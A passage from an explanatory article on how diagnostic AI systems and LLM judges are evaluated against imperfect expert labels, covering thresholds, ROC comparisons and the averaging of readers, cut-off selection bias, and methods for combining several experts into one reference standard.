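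| Probability reported | Score against an expert who always says no | Score against an expert who always says yes | Score against actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |

The system that reports 0% gets a perfect score when it is compared with the expert who always says no. It scores 0.30 when it is compared with outcomes, because it is completely wrong about the 30% of patients who are sick. The system that reports 30% does better against outcomes, where lower scores are better, with 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. An expert with a threshold of 20% would say yes to the same patients, and a system that was certain they were all sick would then get the best score against that expert.

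Testing more patients doesn't help, because the error isn't due to chance. Adding experts doesn't necessarily help either. If ten experts all put the risk at 30% and use a 50% threshold for saying yes, even a soft label, which records the share of yes votes, will be 0%.

The problem also affects tests that mix easy and hard cases. In the earlier example of 100 patients, a system gave probabilities of 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% to groups of 20, 20, 20 and 40 patients, and these matched the actual frequency of disease. Suppose an expert would give each patient the same probability as the system, and answers yes when it is above 50%. The area under the system's ROC curve is 0.85 when measured against outcomes but 1 when measured against the expert's answers, because every patient who gets a yes has a higher probability than every patient who gets a no. Yet the system looks badly calibrated against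 those answers, since the expert says yes to all the patients given 60% and to none of those given 30%. Replacing its probabilities with 100% and 0% would improve its Brier score against the expert from 0.056 to 0 but worsen its score against outcomes from 0.144 to 0.20, so training the system on the expert's answers would reward false certainty.

How much this matters depends on what the system is for. If a hospital also acts only above 50%, it makes no difference whether a patient gets 0% or 30%. If the hospital acts above 20%, the system that reports 0% misses every sick patient in the group. A measure called net benefit makes this difference visible. With n patients and a threshold of t, it is:

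net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 20%, each false positive counts against a system a quarter as much as a true positive counts for it. In a group of 100 patients, the system that reports 30% would lead the hospital to treat all of them, for a net benefit of 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.125. This is equivalent to finding 12.5 sick patients with no false positives. The system that reports 0% has a net benefit of zero.

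*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), the source of the range for brain scans, used this measure to test whether AI could help decide which scans a specialist should read first. The researchers chose the range of 5% to 30% because moving a scan forward unnecessarily does little harm compared with delaying the report of a tumour. They also recalculated the results for groups in which 10% or 25% of patients had a tumour, because the proportion in the test set was 75%. The decision was hypothetical, so the analysis couldn't show that patients would benefit, but readers can see how it weighed the two harms and substitute their own weights.

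Accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the veterinary study, the reference standard was a vote of 10 to 13 radiologists, by which only about 7% of the findings were present. Someone who said no to everything would therefore have been about 93% accurate, while the participating radiologists, with the AI's help, were 90% or 91% accurate. They reported twice as many findings as the vote did, perhaps because they had lower thresholds or because the vote removed findings that only a minority of radiologists had noticed. Either way, their reports were clearly more useful than reports that listed no findings.

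### Raters who would accept either answer

Whether a patient has pneumonia has a right answer, even if nobody knows it, but some questions have no single right answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between ambiguous tasks, which lack the information needed to settle on one interpretation, and vague tasks, which don't make clear where to draw the line. Rating a comment for toxicity can be ambiguous because the answer may depend on who wrote it to whom, which resembles the missing context that divided physicians in HealthBench. The task can also be vague, because a rude comment may be a borderline case even when the rater knows everything about it.

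Raters in these cases may think that both yes and no are reasonable, but most tests force them to choose one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences for language models used as judges, which rate other models' output in place of people. Before relying on such a judge, developers usually collect several people's ratings of each item, combine them into one label, and count how often the judge agrees with that label.

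*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, breaks the forced-choice ratings down into their causes:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* gives the shares of raters who would accept only yes, only no, or both after careful thought. The matrix E describes how mistakes change those views, for instance when a rater overlooks an insult. The matrix F describes how raters who accept both answers pick one, and O gives the resulting shares of yes and no answers.

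In a hypothetical example, 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Some would accept both yes and no as answers, but a quarter of this group overlook the toxic reading and so accept only no.

| | Accept only yes | Accept both | Accept only no |
|---|---|---|---|
| After careful thought (θ*) | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| After mistakes (Eθ*) | 30 | 30 | 40 |

If the 30 people who still accept both answers tend to give the writer the benefit of the doubt, and only a tenth of them pick yes, 33 of the 100 will call the comment toxic. If nine tenths of them pick yes, 57 will. The majority label changes from no to yes, although nobody's understanding of the comment has changed.

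Raters' underlying views can't be worked out from their forced answers. A result of 33 yeses out of 100 could also come from 33 people who accept only yes and 67 who accept only no. Guerdan's team proved that, even if raters make no mistakes, their views can be recovered from forced answers only when there is a separate option for every view a rater might hold.

Raters could instead select every answer they find reasonable, which the researchers call a response set. In the example, 60 people would include yes and 70 would include no. A tester could then accept any answer that at least half of the raters included, which here would allow a judge model to answer either yes or no. The tester could also compare the judge's own response sets with these shares. Another option is to add a "maybe" answer and tell raters always to use it when both yes and no are reasonable. Deciding whether to remove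 the comment would still require a cut-off under either approach, but the tester could choose it openly instead of leaving it to each rater's habits.

Forced choice distorts comparisons most when people and models tend to answer ambiguous items differently. Suppose people and a judge model would both accept either answer for a set of comments, but people usually choose "not toxic" and the model usually chooses "toxic". The model will seem to disagree with people about nearly all of the comments, while a cruder model that never detects the toxic reading will seem to agree with them. In simulations reported in the earlier version, this difference affected the choice of judge more than raters' mistakes did, because mistakes in the human labels lower the scores of all the models compared. One rating per item with a "maybe" option was also as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without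 it.

The final version tested nine commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller. The comparison also depends on response sets being the right standard, which is reasonable for toxicity or helpfulness, where two answers can both be acceptable, but less so for diagnosis. A doctor who is unsure whether a bone is broken doesn't think both answers are correct. Giving a probability would be more informative than ticking both, which would hide whether she puts the chance at 30% or 60%.

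Many existing datasets contain only forced answers, so testers have to guess what raters would otherwise have said. The earlier version did this for a collection of online comments in which some raters had chosen an option that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say". The usual method selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the best of five judges whatever the researchers assumed about those raters. But if at least 30% of them would also have accepted "toxic", Mistral Small's decisions about which comments to remove would have matched people's views more closely. The researchers can't tell from the original answers which assumption is true.

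### Cut-offs chosen after the fact

A tester who tries several cut-offs for turning a system's probabilities into yes-or-no answers, then reports the one that agrees best with the experts, makes the system look better than it is.

Suppose a system has five possible cut-offs and would agree with experts 80% of the time at any of them. In a test of 100 cases, chance typically moves each result up or down by about 4 points. If the five results varied independently, the highest would average nearly 85%. The actual gain is smaller because the results come from the same cases and so rise and fall together somewhat, and it shrinks further with more cases.

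*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this bias for a widely used questionnaire. The researchers drew simulated studies of different sizes from a large database of real participants and picked the best cut-off in each. They then compared the results with the accuracy of a cut-off of 8 in the whole database.

| Participants in each simulated study | Error in sensitivity (percentage points) | Error in specificity (percentage points) |
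|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 |

Sensitivity was affected more, probably because most participants did not have depression, so the sensitivity figures came from fewer people and were more subject to chance. Chance can also affect which cut-off appears best. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2020) note in *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection* that when a study finds an unusual best cut-off, researchers sometimes argue that the patients they studied need a separate cut-off.

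Choosing the cut-off afterwards also gives the system an advantage that does not depend on luck. Suppose that the system and two experts agree on the probability for each of the 100 patients. One expert has a threshold of 20% and supplies the reference standard, so the correct answer is yes for 60 patients. The other has a threshold of 50%, says yes to only 40, and scores 80%. A tester who adjusts the system's cut-off to match the reference will give it a score of 100%. The system appears to beat the second expert by 20 points, but only because the expert's threshold was not adjusted in the same way. Averaging several experts' operating points, a common way of comparing them with a system, does not remove this advantage.

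The remedy is to fix the cut-off before looking at the test results. A tester can derive it from how harmful each of the two mistakes is, if the system's probabilities are well calibrated, or choose it using a separate set of cases. Fogliato's team took the second course and used the 60% cut-off that the system already used in practice. The system's developers had first adjusted the individual models to maximise Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), then moved the combined system's cut-off to 60% because that improved accuracy.

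Those two rules weigh missed findings and false alarms very differently. When 7% of findings are present, as in the experiment, one missed finding lowers Youden's J as much as 13 or 14 false alarms, while accuracy counts the two errors equally. The system also used the same cut-off for all 33 findings, although the lead radiologist had classed some as needing immediate care and others as dangerous to report and treat when absent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that adjusting the cut-off for each type of finding could change the final diagnoses. A tester can allow for these differences without reintroducing the bias by choosing a cut-off for each finding in advance, or by naming a range of cut-offs and reporting the results across all of it.

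## Comparing yes-or-no experts with a system that gives scores

A tester can avoid choosing a threshold for a system by plotting its ROC curve, which has a point for every threshold. An expert who answers only yes or no supplies one point. If that point falls below the curve, researchers often conclude that the system is better than the expert.

### What a point below the curve means

In the earlier example of 100 patients, the system's 60% threshold caught 75% of the sick patients and raised false alarms for about 17% of the healthy ones. Suppose an expert has the same false positive rate but catches only 60% of the sick patients. The expert's point is then directly below the system's curve. The hospital could also match the expert's 60% with fewer false alarms by acting on every patient given a score of 90% and a random half of those given 60%. It would then catch 24 of the 40 sick patients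 and raise false alarms for 6 of the 60 healthy ones, or 10%. If it acted on more than half, but not all, of the patients given 60%, it would catch more sick patients than the expert and raise fewer false alarms.

If an expert's point lies on the system's curve but away from the threshold the hospital uses, the expert differs from the system only in how they balance missed cases against false alarms.

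A point below the curve is harder to interpret when it stands for several experts, or for one expert whose threshold changes from patient to patient.

### How averaging makes readers look worse

Most tests in radiology use several readers, the people who interpret the images. Testers often average the readers' sensitivities and, separately, their false positive rates, then plot the result as the "average reader". If the readers have different thresholds, this point falls below the curve even when every reader is exactly on it.

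Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, makes the effect easy to calculate. Each image gives a reader some level of suspicion. Among healthy patients, these levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among sick patients, they follow the same bell curve shifted upwards by a distance called d′. The reader says yes when the suspicion is above his or her threshold. A more skilled reader has a larger d′, whatever the threshold. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* gives the formula for calculating d′ from a reader's answers, where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

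d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

Readers can move a long way along an ROC curve, trading sensitivity against specificity, without becoming more or less skilled. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, radiologists who could recall as many women as they liked for further tests had a median sensitivity of 80% and a median specificity of 81%. When the researchers limited recalls to 10% of cases, the medians were 55% and 95%. Those medians correspond to a d′ of about 1.7 without the limit and 1.8 with it.

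Suppose two readers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a threshold of 0 and the other a threshold of 2. The last column of the table shows a weaker system, with a d′ of about 1.5.

| | False positive rate | Readers' sensitivity | Weaker system's sensitivity at that false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with a threshold of 0 | 50% | 98% | 93% |
| Reader with a threshold of 2 | 2% | 50% | 30% |
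| Average of the two readers | 26% | 74% | 80% |
| Either reader with a threshold of 0.64 | 26% | 91% | 80% |

The readers' average false positive rate is 0.26 and their average sensitivity is 0.74, but their common curve gives a sensitivity of 0.91 at that false positive rate. The system has a lower sensitivity than each reader at that reader's false positive rate, and the area under its curve is 0.85, compared with 0.92 for the readers' common curve. However, the system's curve passes above the readers' average point, so a tester who plotted only that point would conclude that the system was better.

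The reason is geometric. An ROC curve of this kind bows upwards, so a straight line between two points on it runs underneath, and the average of the two points is the middle of that line. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) identified this as a case of Jensen's inequality. If f is the curve that gives the sensitivity for each false positive rate α, and the readers have different false positive rates, then:

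average of f(α) < f(average of α)

The shortfall depends on how far apart the thresholds are. If the two readers had thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2, averaging would lower their sensitivity by only about 1 percentage point, not 17.

The average describes the odds for patients who see one of the two readers at random. They have a 74% chance of detection if they are sick and a 26% chance of a false alarm if they are healthy. The weaker system could improve on that, but the hospital would gain more by getting the readers to agree on a threshold, because the loss comes from their different thresholds rather than from how well they read the images.

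### Summary curves

Researchers who combine studies of diagnostic tests have known for decades that averaging sensitivity and specificity separately generally makes a test look less accurate than it is. Irwig and colleagues warned about this in 1994. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) applied the criticism to medical AI, citing a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing AI with people reported separate averages or measures derived from them.

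Their alternative is to treat each reader like a separate study and fit a summary ROC curve through all the readers' points. This needs only four counts per reader: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The model they used assumes that a reader's sensitivity is a power of the false positive rate:

sensitivity = (false positive rate)^θ, which gives an area under the curve of 1 / (1 + θ)

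A smaller θ means a better reader. The model lets θ vary between readers, so the confidence interval around the summary curve reflects the number of readers as well as the number of cases. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used the model to reanalyse several well-known comparisons, including these three.

| Task | Area for the system | Area for the readers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
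| Knee abnormalities on MRI scans | 0.94 | 0.95 (0.94–0.97) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (CheXNet) | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66–0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, Esteva and colleagues asked 22 dermatologists whether lesions needed a biopsy. The average dermatologist's point fell below the system's curve, but the summary curve suggests that the dermatologists were slightly better than the system. Judged by that curve, only 4 of the 22 were worse than the average point that was supposed to represent them.

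Averaging made little difference for CheXNet, where the average point was close to the summary curve. The main problem was the small number of readers. The original paper reported that the system's F1 score was significantly higher than the average of four radiologists. But the test had only about 60 cases of pneumonia, and the system's area under the curve of 0.77 is well within the radiologists' interval, so four other radiologists might have done better.

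These reanalyses are approximate because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had the raw data for only one of their five examples, a study of 301 people classifying skin lesions. For the other four, they estimated readers' results by eye from published figures. In the study with raw data, the average points were again well below the summary curves.

The areas also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* points out that any measure of accuracy calculated from a single point implies a particular curve shape. The power formula gives areas of 0.97 and 0.85 for the two equally skilled readers in the example. A difference of 0.03, as in the skin cancer study, is therefore weak evidence that the dermatologists were better, though it removes the original reason for thinking they were worse.

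Readers differ in how well they distinguish cancer from non-cancer, as well as in their thresholds. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (2008) describes a study of 123 radiologists whose sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100% and varied substantially even among those with similar false positive rates. Some of this variation must be chance, since each radiologist had read only about 290 mammograms on average and few of those would have shown cancer. The rest suggests that the radiologists were on different curves, which a single summary curve would hide.

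### Reader studies in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still average readers' sensitivity and specificity separately. *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) compares a system with the average of four readers on 118 X-rays. The system's sensitivity was 67.9 percentage points higher for dark areas around tooth roots, which can be a sign of infection, and 4.7 points higher for missing teeth. Its specificity for both was within the 5-point margin the researchers set in advance. Averaging is unlikely to explain the larger difference in sensitivity, but it could explain the smaller one if the readers had very different thresholds.

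*Artificial intelligence for ultrasound-based differentiation of soft tissue liposarcoma from benign masses* also gives averages, but it includes each reader's results. The two specialists had almost the same sensitivity and specificity, so averaging them did little harm. The system found 24 of 25 cancers and raised 2 false alarms among 70 benign masses. One specialist found 20 cancers with no false alarms, and the other found 21 with one. Part of the system's advantage may therefore come from a lower threshold for calling a mass cancerous.

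A more serious mismatch appears in *An ensemble machine learning model based on magnetic resonance imaging features*, which tests a model for diagnosing endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The paper reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.824 for one radiologist and 0.938 for the model. After rounding, the radiologist's area equals the average of a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 79.0%. Joining a single point to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives the same area, so the radiologist's figure apparently comes from yes-or-no answers, while the model's comes from a full curve.

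Applying the straight-line method to the model, or assuming that the radiologist's curve has the bell-curve shape used above, would make the comparison fairer. At its own threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 92.0% and a specificity of 79.6%, which would give it an area of 0.858 by the straight-line method. With the bell-curve shape, the radiologist's area would be about 0.91. Either way, the gap between them shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.03.

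Other recent studies avoid these problems. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares each system with each of two readers separately. One reader had 86% sensitivity and 86% specificity, and the other had 90% and 74%, so their thresholds probably differed. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* gives separate curves for the AI and each of four radiologists.

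### When a capable doctor falls below the curve

Comparing readers one at a time removes the averaging bias, but a single reader's point can still fall below the curve for the same reason. If a reader with a d′ of 2 uses a threshold of 0 for half of the patients and 2 for the other half, and both halves have the same share of sick patients, the combined results are again a false positive rate of 26% and a sensitivity of 74%.

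An expert may have good reasons to use different thresholds for different people. Feng and colleagues studied doctors in China who assessed whether couples planning a pregnancy had a high risk of a bad outcome. The risk probably rises with age. But a doctor may be especially reluctant to call a healthy older couple high-risk, because the couple might then give up their chance of having a child. The doctor would then need stronger evidence for older couples than for younger ones. An ROC curve doesn't reflect such differences, because each point on it uses the same threshold for everyone.

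Doctors and systems also have different information. A doctor may notice a patient's complexion, or learn something in conversation that isn't in the records. If doctors use this extra information correctly and all apply the same threshold, their point will be above the system's curve. But varying thresholds can more than cancel this advantage, so even doctors who know more than the system can end up below the curve. A doctor who lacks test results that the system has may also fall below the curve, even if they make good use of the information they have.

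Feng and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of 192,551 couples and 1,526 doctors. The doctors' combined point was well below the curve of a neural network trained to predict bad outcomes. The researchers then divided some of the couples by whether an earlier pregnancy had gone badly. The doctors' point was on or slightly above the network's curve in both groups, but fell below it when the researchers recombined them.

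This shows that varying thresholds can hide good performance, but it does not show that they explain the doctors' results as a whole, because Feng and colleagues removed the doctors who did worse than the network before dividing the couples. That left only about 4,100 couples.

Feng, Hong and colleagues later repeated the warning in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023), but assumed that each doctor applies one threshold to all patients. On that assumption, a doctor whose true point is below the curve has less information than the algorithm or uses it less well. The tester still has to estimate the true point. The median doctor had made about 400 diagnoses. If 5% of those pregnancies had gone badly, the doctor's measured sensitivity would depend on just 20 cases, and if the true sensitivity were 50%, chance would typically move the measured figure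 up or down by 11 percentage points.

After allowing for such errors, Feng and colleagues concluded that their algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. When they replaced those doctors' diagnoses with the algorithm's in a separate part of the data, overall sensitivity rose by 46.6% and the false positive rate fell by 10.1%, both relative to the original rates. They also cited research suggesting that differences in doctors' preferences alone can't explain their performance. Still, the method can't distinguish a less skilled doctor from one who had good reasons for treating some patients differently, so it would replace both.

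### Asking readers for scores

If readers give each case a graded score, the tester can draw a curve for each reader and compare it directly with the system's. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the curve depends only on how they rank the cases.

Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, had to work with both yes-or-no answers and scores. In screening data from a Swedish hospital, radiologists had recorded only whether to recall each woman, with a sensitivity of 66% and a false positive rate of 11%. To estimate the area under their ROC curve from this single point, Mastrianni and colleagues assumed that the curve had the same general shape as the AI's. Other assumptions would give different areas.

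| Assumed shape of the radiologists' curve | Area |
|---|---|
| Straight lines from the point to the corners of the plot | 0.78 |
| Same general shape as the AI's curve | 0.85 |
| Bell curves of equal width, as in the example above | 0.88 |

The AI's area was 0.91, so its lead could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.13, depending on a shape that nobody observed.

A Dutch study in the same analysis didn't have this problem. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. For each woman, they rated the likelihood of cancer on a slider from 0 to 100 and decided whether to recall her. Mastrianni and colleagues were wary of averaging the radiologists, so they chose one whose area under the ROC curve was close to the median, at 0.93. The result therefore describes a real radiologist, but it depends on one person's reading of 150 cases.

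Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object to asking clinicians for graded scores on tasks where they normally answer yes or no. Radiologists report that a lung nodule is present or absent, and have no experience of scoring it out of 100. Asking them to do so may change how they judge the image. The curve would then describe their performance on a task they don't do at work.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study*, tested whether giving scores changes how well radiologists perform. Nine radiologists gave each of 155 mammograms both a recall decision and a score from 0 to 100. If scoring had changed their performance, their yes-or-no points would have been off the curves drawn from their scores. On average, sensitivity at the same specificity differed by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 6). The intervals for individual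 radiologists were about 20 points wide, so the scale could still have affected some of them.

Taking part in a test may affect experts' judgements more than the scale they use to record them. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues compared radiologists' readings in the clinic with their later readings of the same mammograms in a laboratory study. The radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another. Asking only for yes-or-no answers in a laboratory would not avoid this effect.

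Scores can also mislead. In the study that limited recalls, the median area under the curve fell from 0.84 to 0.75 under the 10% limit, even though the median sensitivity and specificity implied the same d′ as before. Perhaps the radiologists stopped distinguishing between images they did not intend to recall.

Better scores may also change few decisions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI assistance increased the area under the curve for all six readers, significantly for three. But their pooled sensitivity rose by 2.1 percentage points and their specificity by 7.6, and neither change was statistically significant. A tester who wants to know what will happen to patients therefore needs the readers' decisions as well as their scores. The Dutch study collected both, and *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm*, from a textbook, describes a six-point scale that yields both a curve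 and a single clear operating point.

The objection has less force where clinicians already use grades. Radiologists, for example, use the Lung-RADS scale to grade lung cancer screening scans by how suspicious they look. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) uses six radiologists' Lung-RADS grades to obtain several operating points, one for each possible cut-off grade. Its model had higher sensitivity and specificity than the radiologists at these points, except for sensitivity at one of the highest grades when earlier scans were available.

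Clinical scales have few grades, which makes estimates of the area under the ROC curve less precise. Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz (2010), in *Rating scales for observer performance studies*, compared BI-RADS, the clinical scale for mammograms, with a nine-point scale. The areas were similar, but the confidence intervals were substantially narrower with nine points. A tester who uses the clinical scale will therefore need more cases or more readers to detect the same difference between a system and the experts.

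## Combining several experts into one reference standard

One expert is a weak basis for a reference standard, because that person's slips and habits count as the truth. Testers therefore often ask several experts and combine their answers into one per case by voting, holding a discussion, asking someone senior to decide or using a statistical model. Each method depends on different assumptions about the experts.

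### Majority vote

If experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five 94%. Real panels can benefit too. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports a gain from pooling separate readings of spine images, including X-rays of 300 patients read by 13 people.

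Even when experts' mistakes are unrelated, each expert must also be more likely to be right than wrong about the case in question. If a fracture is so faint that only 40% of radiologists see it, a majority of three will find it 35% of the time and a majority of five only 32%. Enlarging the panel improves the answers to cases that most experts get right, but it makes errors more likely on cases like this one, which most get wrong.

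Even where voting helps, a small panel can still make many errors. Resnick and colleagues calculated how often a system that is right 99% of the time would agree with raters who each recognised 80% of the positive cases and 70% of the negative ones. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the system would agree with a single rater 74% of the time and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time. A tester who treated the majority's answers as correct would therefore put the system's error rate at 12% instead of 1%.

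### Discussion and adjudication

Experts can also answer separately and then meet to settle their differences, like the three pathologists who set the standard for the breast biopsy study. Discussion can correct a mistake that a vote would preserve, for instance when one radiologist points out a faint line that two others missed. But it works only if the experts follow the best argument rather than defer to the most senior or confident person. The final label doesn't show which they did, so their separate answers are worth keeping.

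To save time, many researchers discuss only the disagreements. In *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets*, two neuroradiologists independently labelled 3,000 brain scan reports as normal or abnormal, and a third helped them decide the reports on which they differed. Suppose two such readers are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. They agree on 82% of cases, so the third reader reviews only 18%. If the third reader is also right on 90% of those, 97% of the final labels are correct, the same as if all three had voted on every case.

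A better third reader could raise the reference standard's accuracy to 99% at most. The two original readers are both wrong about the remaining 1% of cases, and nobody reviews those cases because the two readers agreed. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, undetected errors could affect up to 10% of cases.

Another approach is to let a senior expert settle disagreements. In *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography*, a study of hospital records, two trainee radiologists tried to resolve their differences and passed those they couldn't resolve to a consultant. This assumes that the senior person is more accurate, which is hard to check without confirmed answers.

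Seniority may not be enough to qualify one expert to settle disagreements among the others. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant rated how ill patients were, on a scale from A to E, from the same 60 sets of measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Kappa was only 0.38. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and tested the models on 2,600 records from another dataset, half from patients about to leave intensive care alive and half from patients about to die there. They concluded that there may not always be a "super expert" whose judgement should settle disagreements.

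Majority vote did not solve the problem either, since models trained on the majority ratings were consistently worse than the best available models. The researchers usually got better models by taking a majority only among consultants whose ratings a model could learn to reproduce. But this is indirect evidence about the consultants, because a model trained on 60 examples can fail for many reasons, and a consultant who follows a simple rule is easy to imitate even if the rule is wrong.

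### Estimating each expert's error rates

A vote gives a careful expert and a careless one the same weight. Dawid and Skene published a model in 1979 that estimates how often each expert makes each kind of mistake, even if nobody knows the true answers. For yes-or-no questions, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each case as provisionally true.
2. Estimate each expert's sensitivity and specificity against those answers.
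3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that the true answer to each case is yes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the model starts with the odds that any case is positive and multiplies them by one factor for each expert:

factor = chance of the expert's answer if the truth is yes / chance of that answer if the truth is no

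Suppose half of all cases are positive, so the starting odds are 1. Expert A has 95% sensitivity and specificity, while B and C have 70%. A says yes to a case, and B and C say no. A's yes multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each no multiplies them by 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43. The odds become 19 × 0.43 × 0.43 ≈ 3.5, which is a probability of 78%. Yes is therefore the more likely answer under the model, although the majority said no.

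The model assumes that the experts' mistakes are unrelated, as do the latent-class methods for estimating a system's accuracy. It also assumes that an expert is as likely to miss an obvious tumour as a faint one. Yes-or-no answers require at least three experts, and three leave no spare data for checking these assumptions. This is because there are seven unknowns (two error rates for each expert and the share of positive cases), and the eight possible patterns of answers give only seven independent proportions.

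If B and C trained together and make the same mistakes, the model will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. It will then give them too much weight and A too little. As Resnick and colleagues note, the result is still only a proxy for the truth.

### How many experts a panel needs

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how the reliability of a panel grows with its size. Reliability here means the share of the variation in the answers that reflects differences between cases, with the rest being noise from the experts. If one expert's reliability is r, the noise makes up 1 − r. Averaging the answers of k experts preserves the differences between cases but divides the noise by k, as long as each expert's noise is unrelated to the others'. The panel's reliability is therefore:

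R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues (1999), in *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports*, measured r for a fairly simple task. They asked 24 physicians to read chest X-ray reports and judge whether each of nine conditions was present. A single physician's reliability averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 depending on the condition. The physicians were most consistent about collapsed lungs and the presence of a central line (a tube into a large vein), and least consistent about pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. An earlier study of a more complex task found a reliability of 0.19.

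The formula gives these values for panels of different sizes.

| Experts on the panel | r = 0.19 | r = 0.67 | r = 0.80 | r = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Hripcsak's team found that one or two physicians were enough for a reliability of 0.70, while 0.95 required six physicians on average. They concluded that one physician of proven reliability could set a standard for measuring a system's overall performance, but that judging the system case by case would require six. A developer who wants to know why a system failed on a particular patient has to trust that patient's label. More labelling errors are acceptable when averaging over many cases, although they still lower the measured accuracy, as they did for the system that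 was right 99% of the time.

The number of experts needed depends on how reliable their individual judgements are, so six is not a general rule. With r at 0.80, the formula requires only five experts to reach a combined reliability of 0.95. The average across conditions was probably higher than five because the hardest condition needed ten. The complex task, with a reliability of 0.19, would need 81 experts.

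Adding experts may also not be the cheapest way to improve reliability. The X-ray study used physicians from two sites, and the differences between the sites resulted from changes to the definitions of the conditions. Clearer definitions might have helped more than extra readers. High reliability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because experts can agree on a wrong answer.

### How the choice of panel changes the result

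The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that all experts are equally good. In practice, replacing one or two of them can change which cases count as positive. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) asked specialists which of 604 EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) showed electrographic status epilepticus, a prolonged or nearly continuous seizure that needs urgent treatment. Five specialists read every recording, and two others read 382 of them. The researchers also tested an AI system made by Ceribell, which employs several of them.

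The majority identified the condition in 8 recordings. Of the five specialists who read every recording, the strictest identified it in 1 and the most lenient in about 91 (inferred from the published sensitivity and specificity).

To compare people and the system fairly, the researchers left out one specialist at a time and scored both that specialist and the system against the majority opinion of the others.

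| Specialist left out | Positive recordings according to the others | That specialist's sensitivity | System's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 (read 382) | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 7 (read 382) | 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The specialists' sensitivity ranged from 12.5% to 100%, and the system's from 66.7% to 100%. The system's sensitivity varied even though it never missed more than one positive recording, because one miss lowers sensitivity by 12.5 points when there are eight positive recordings and by 33 points when there are three.

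Leaving out one of the five specialists also made the majority rule stricter. A majority is three votes with either five voters or four, so the required share rose from 60% to 75%. Without the most lenient specialist, only three recordings qualified.

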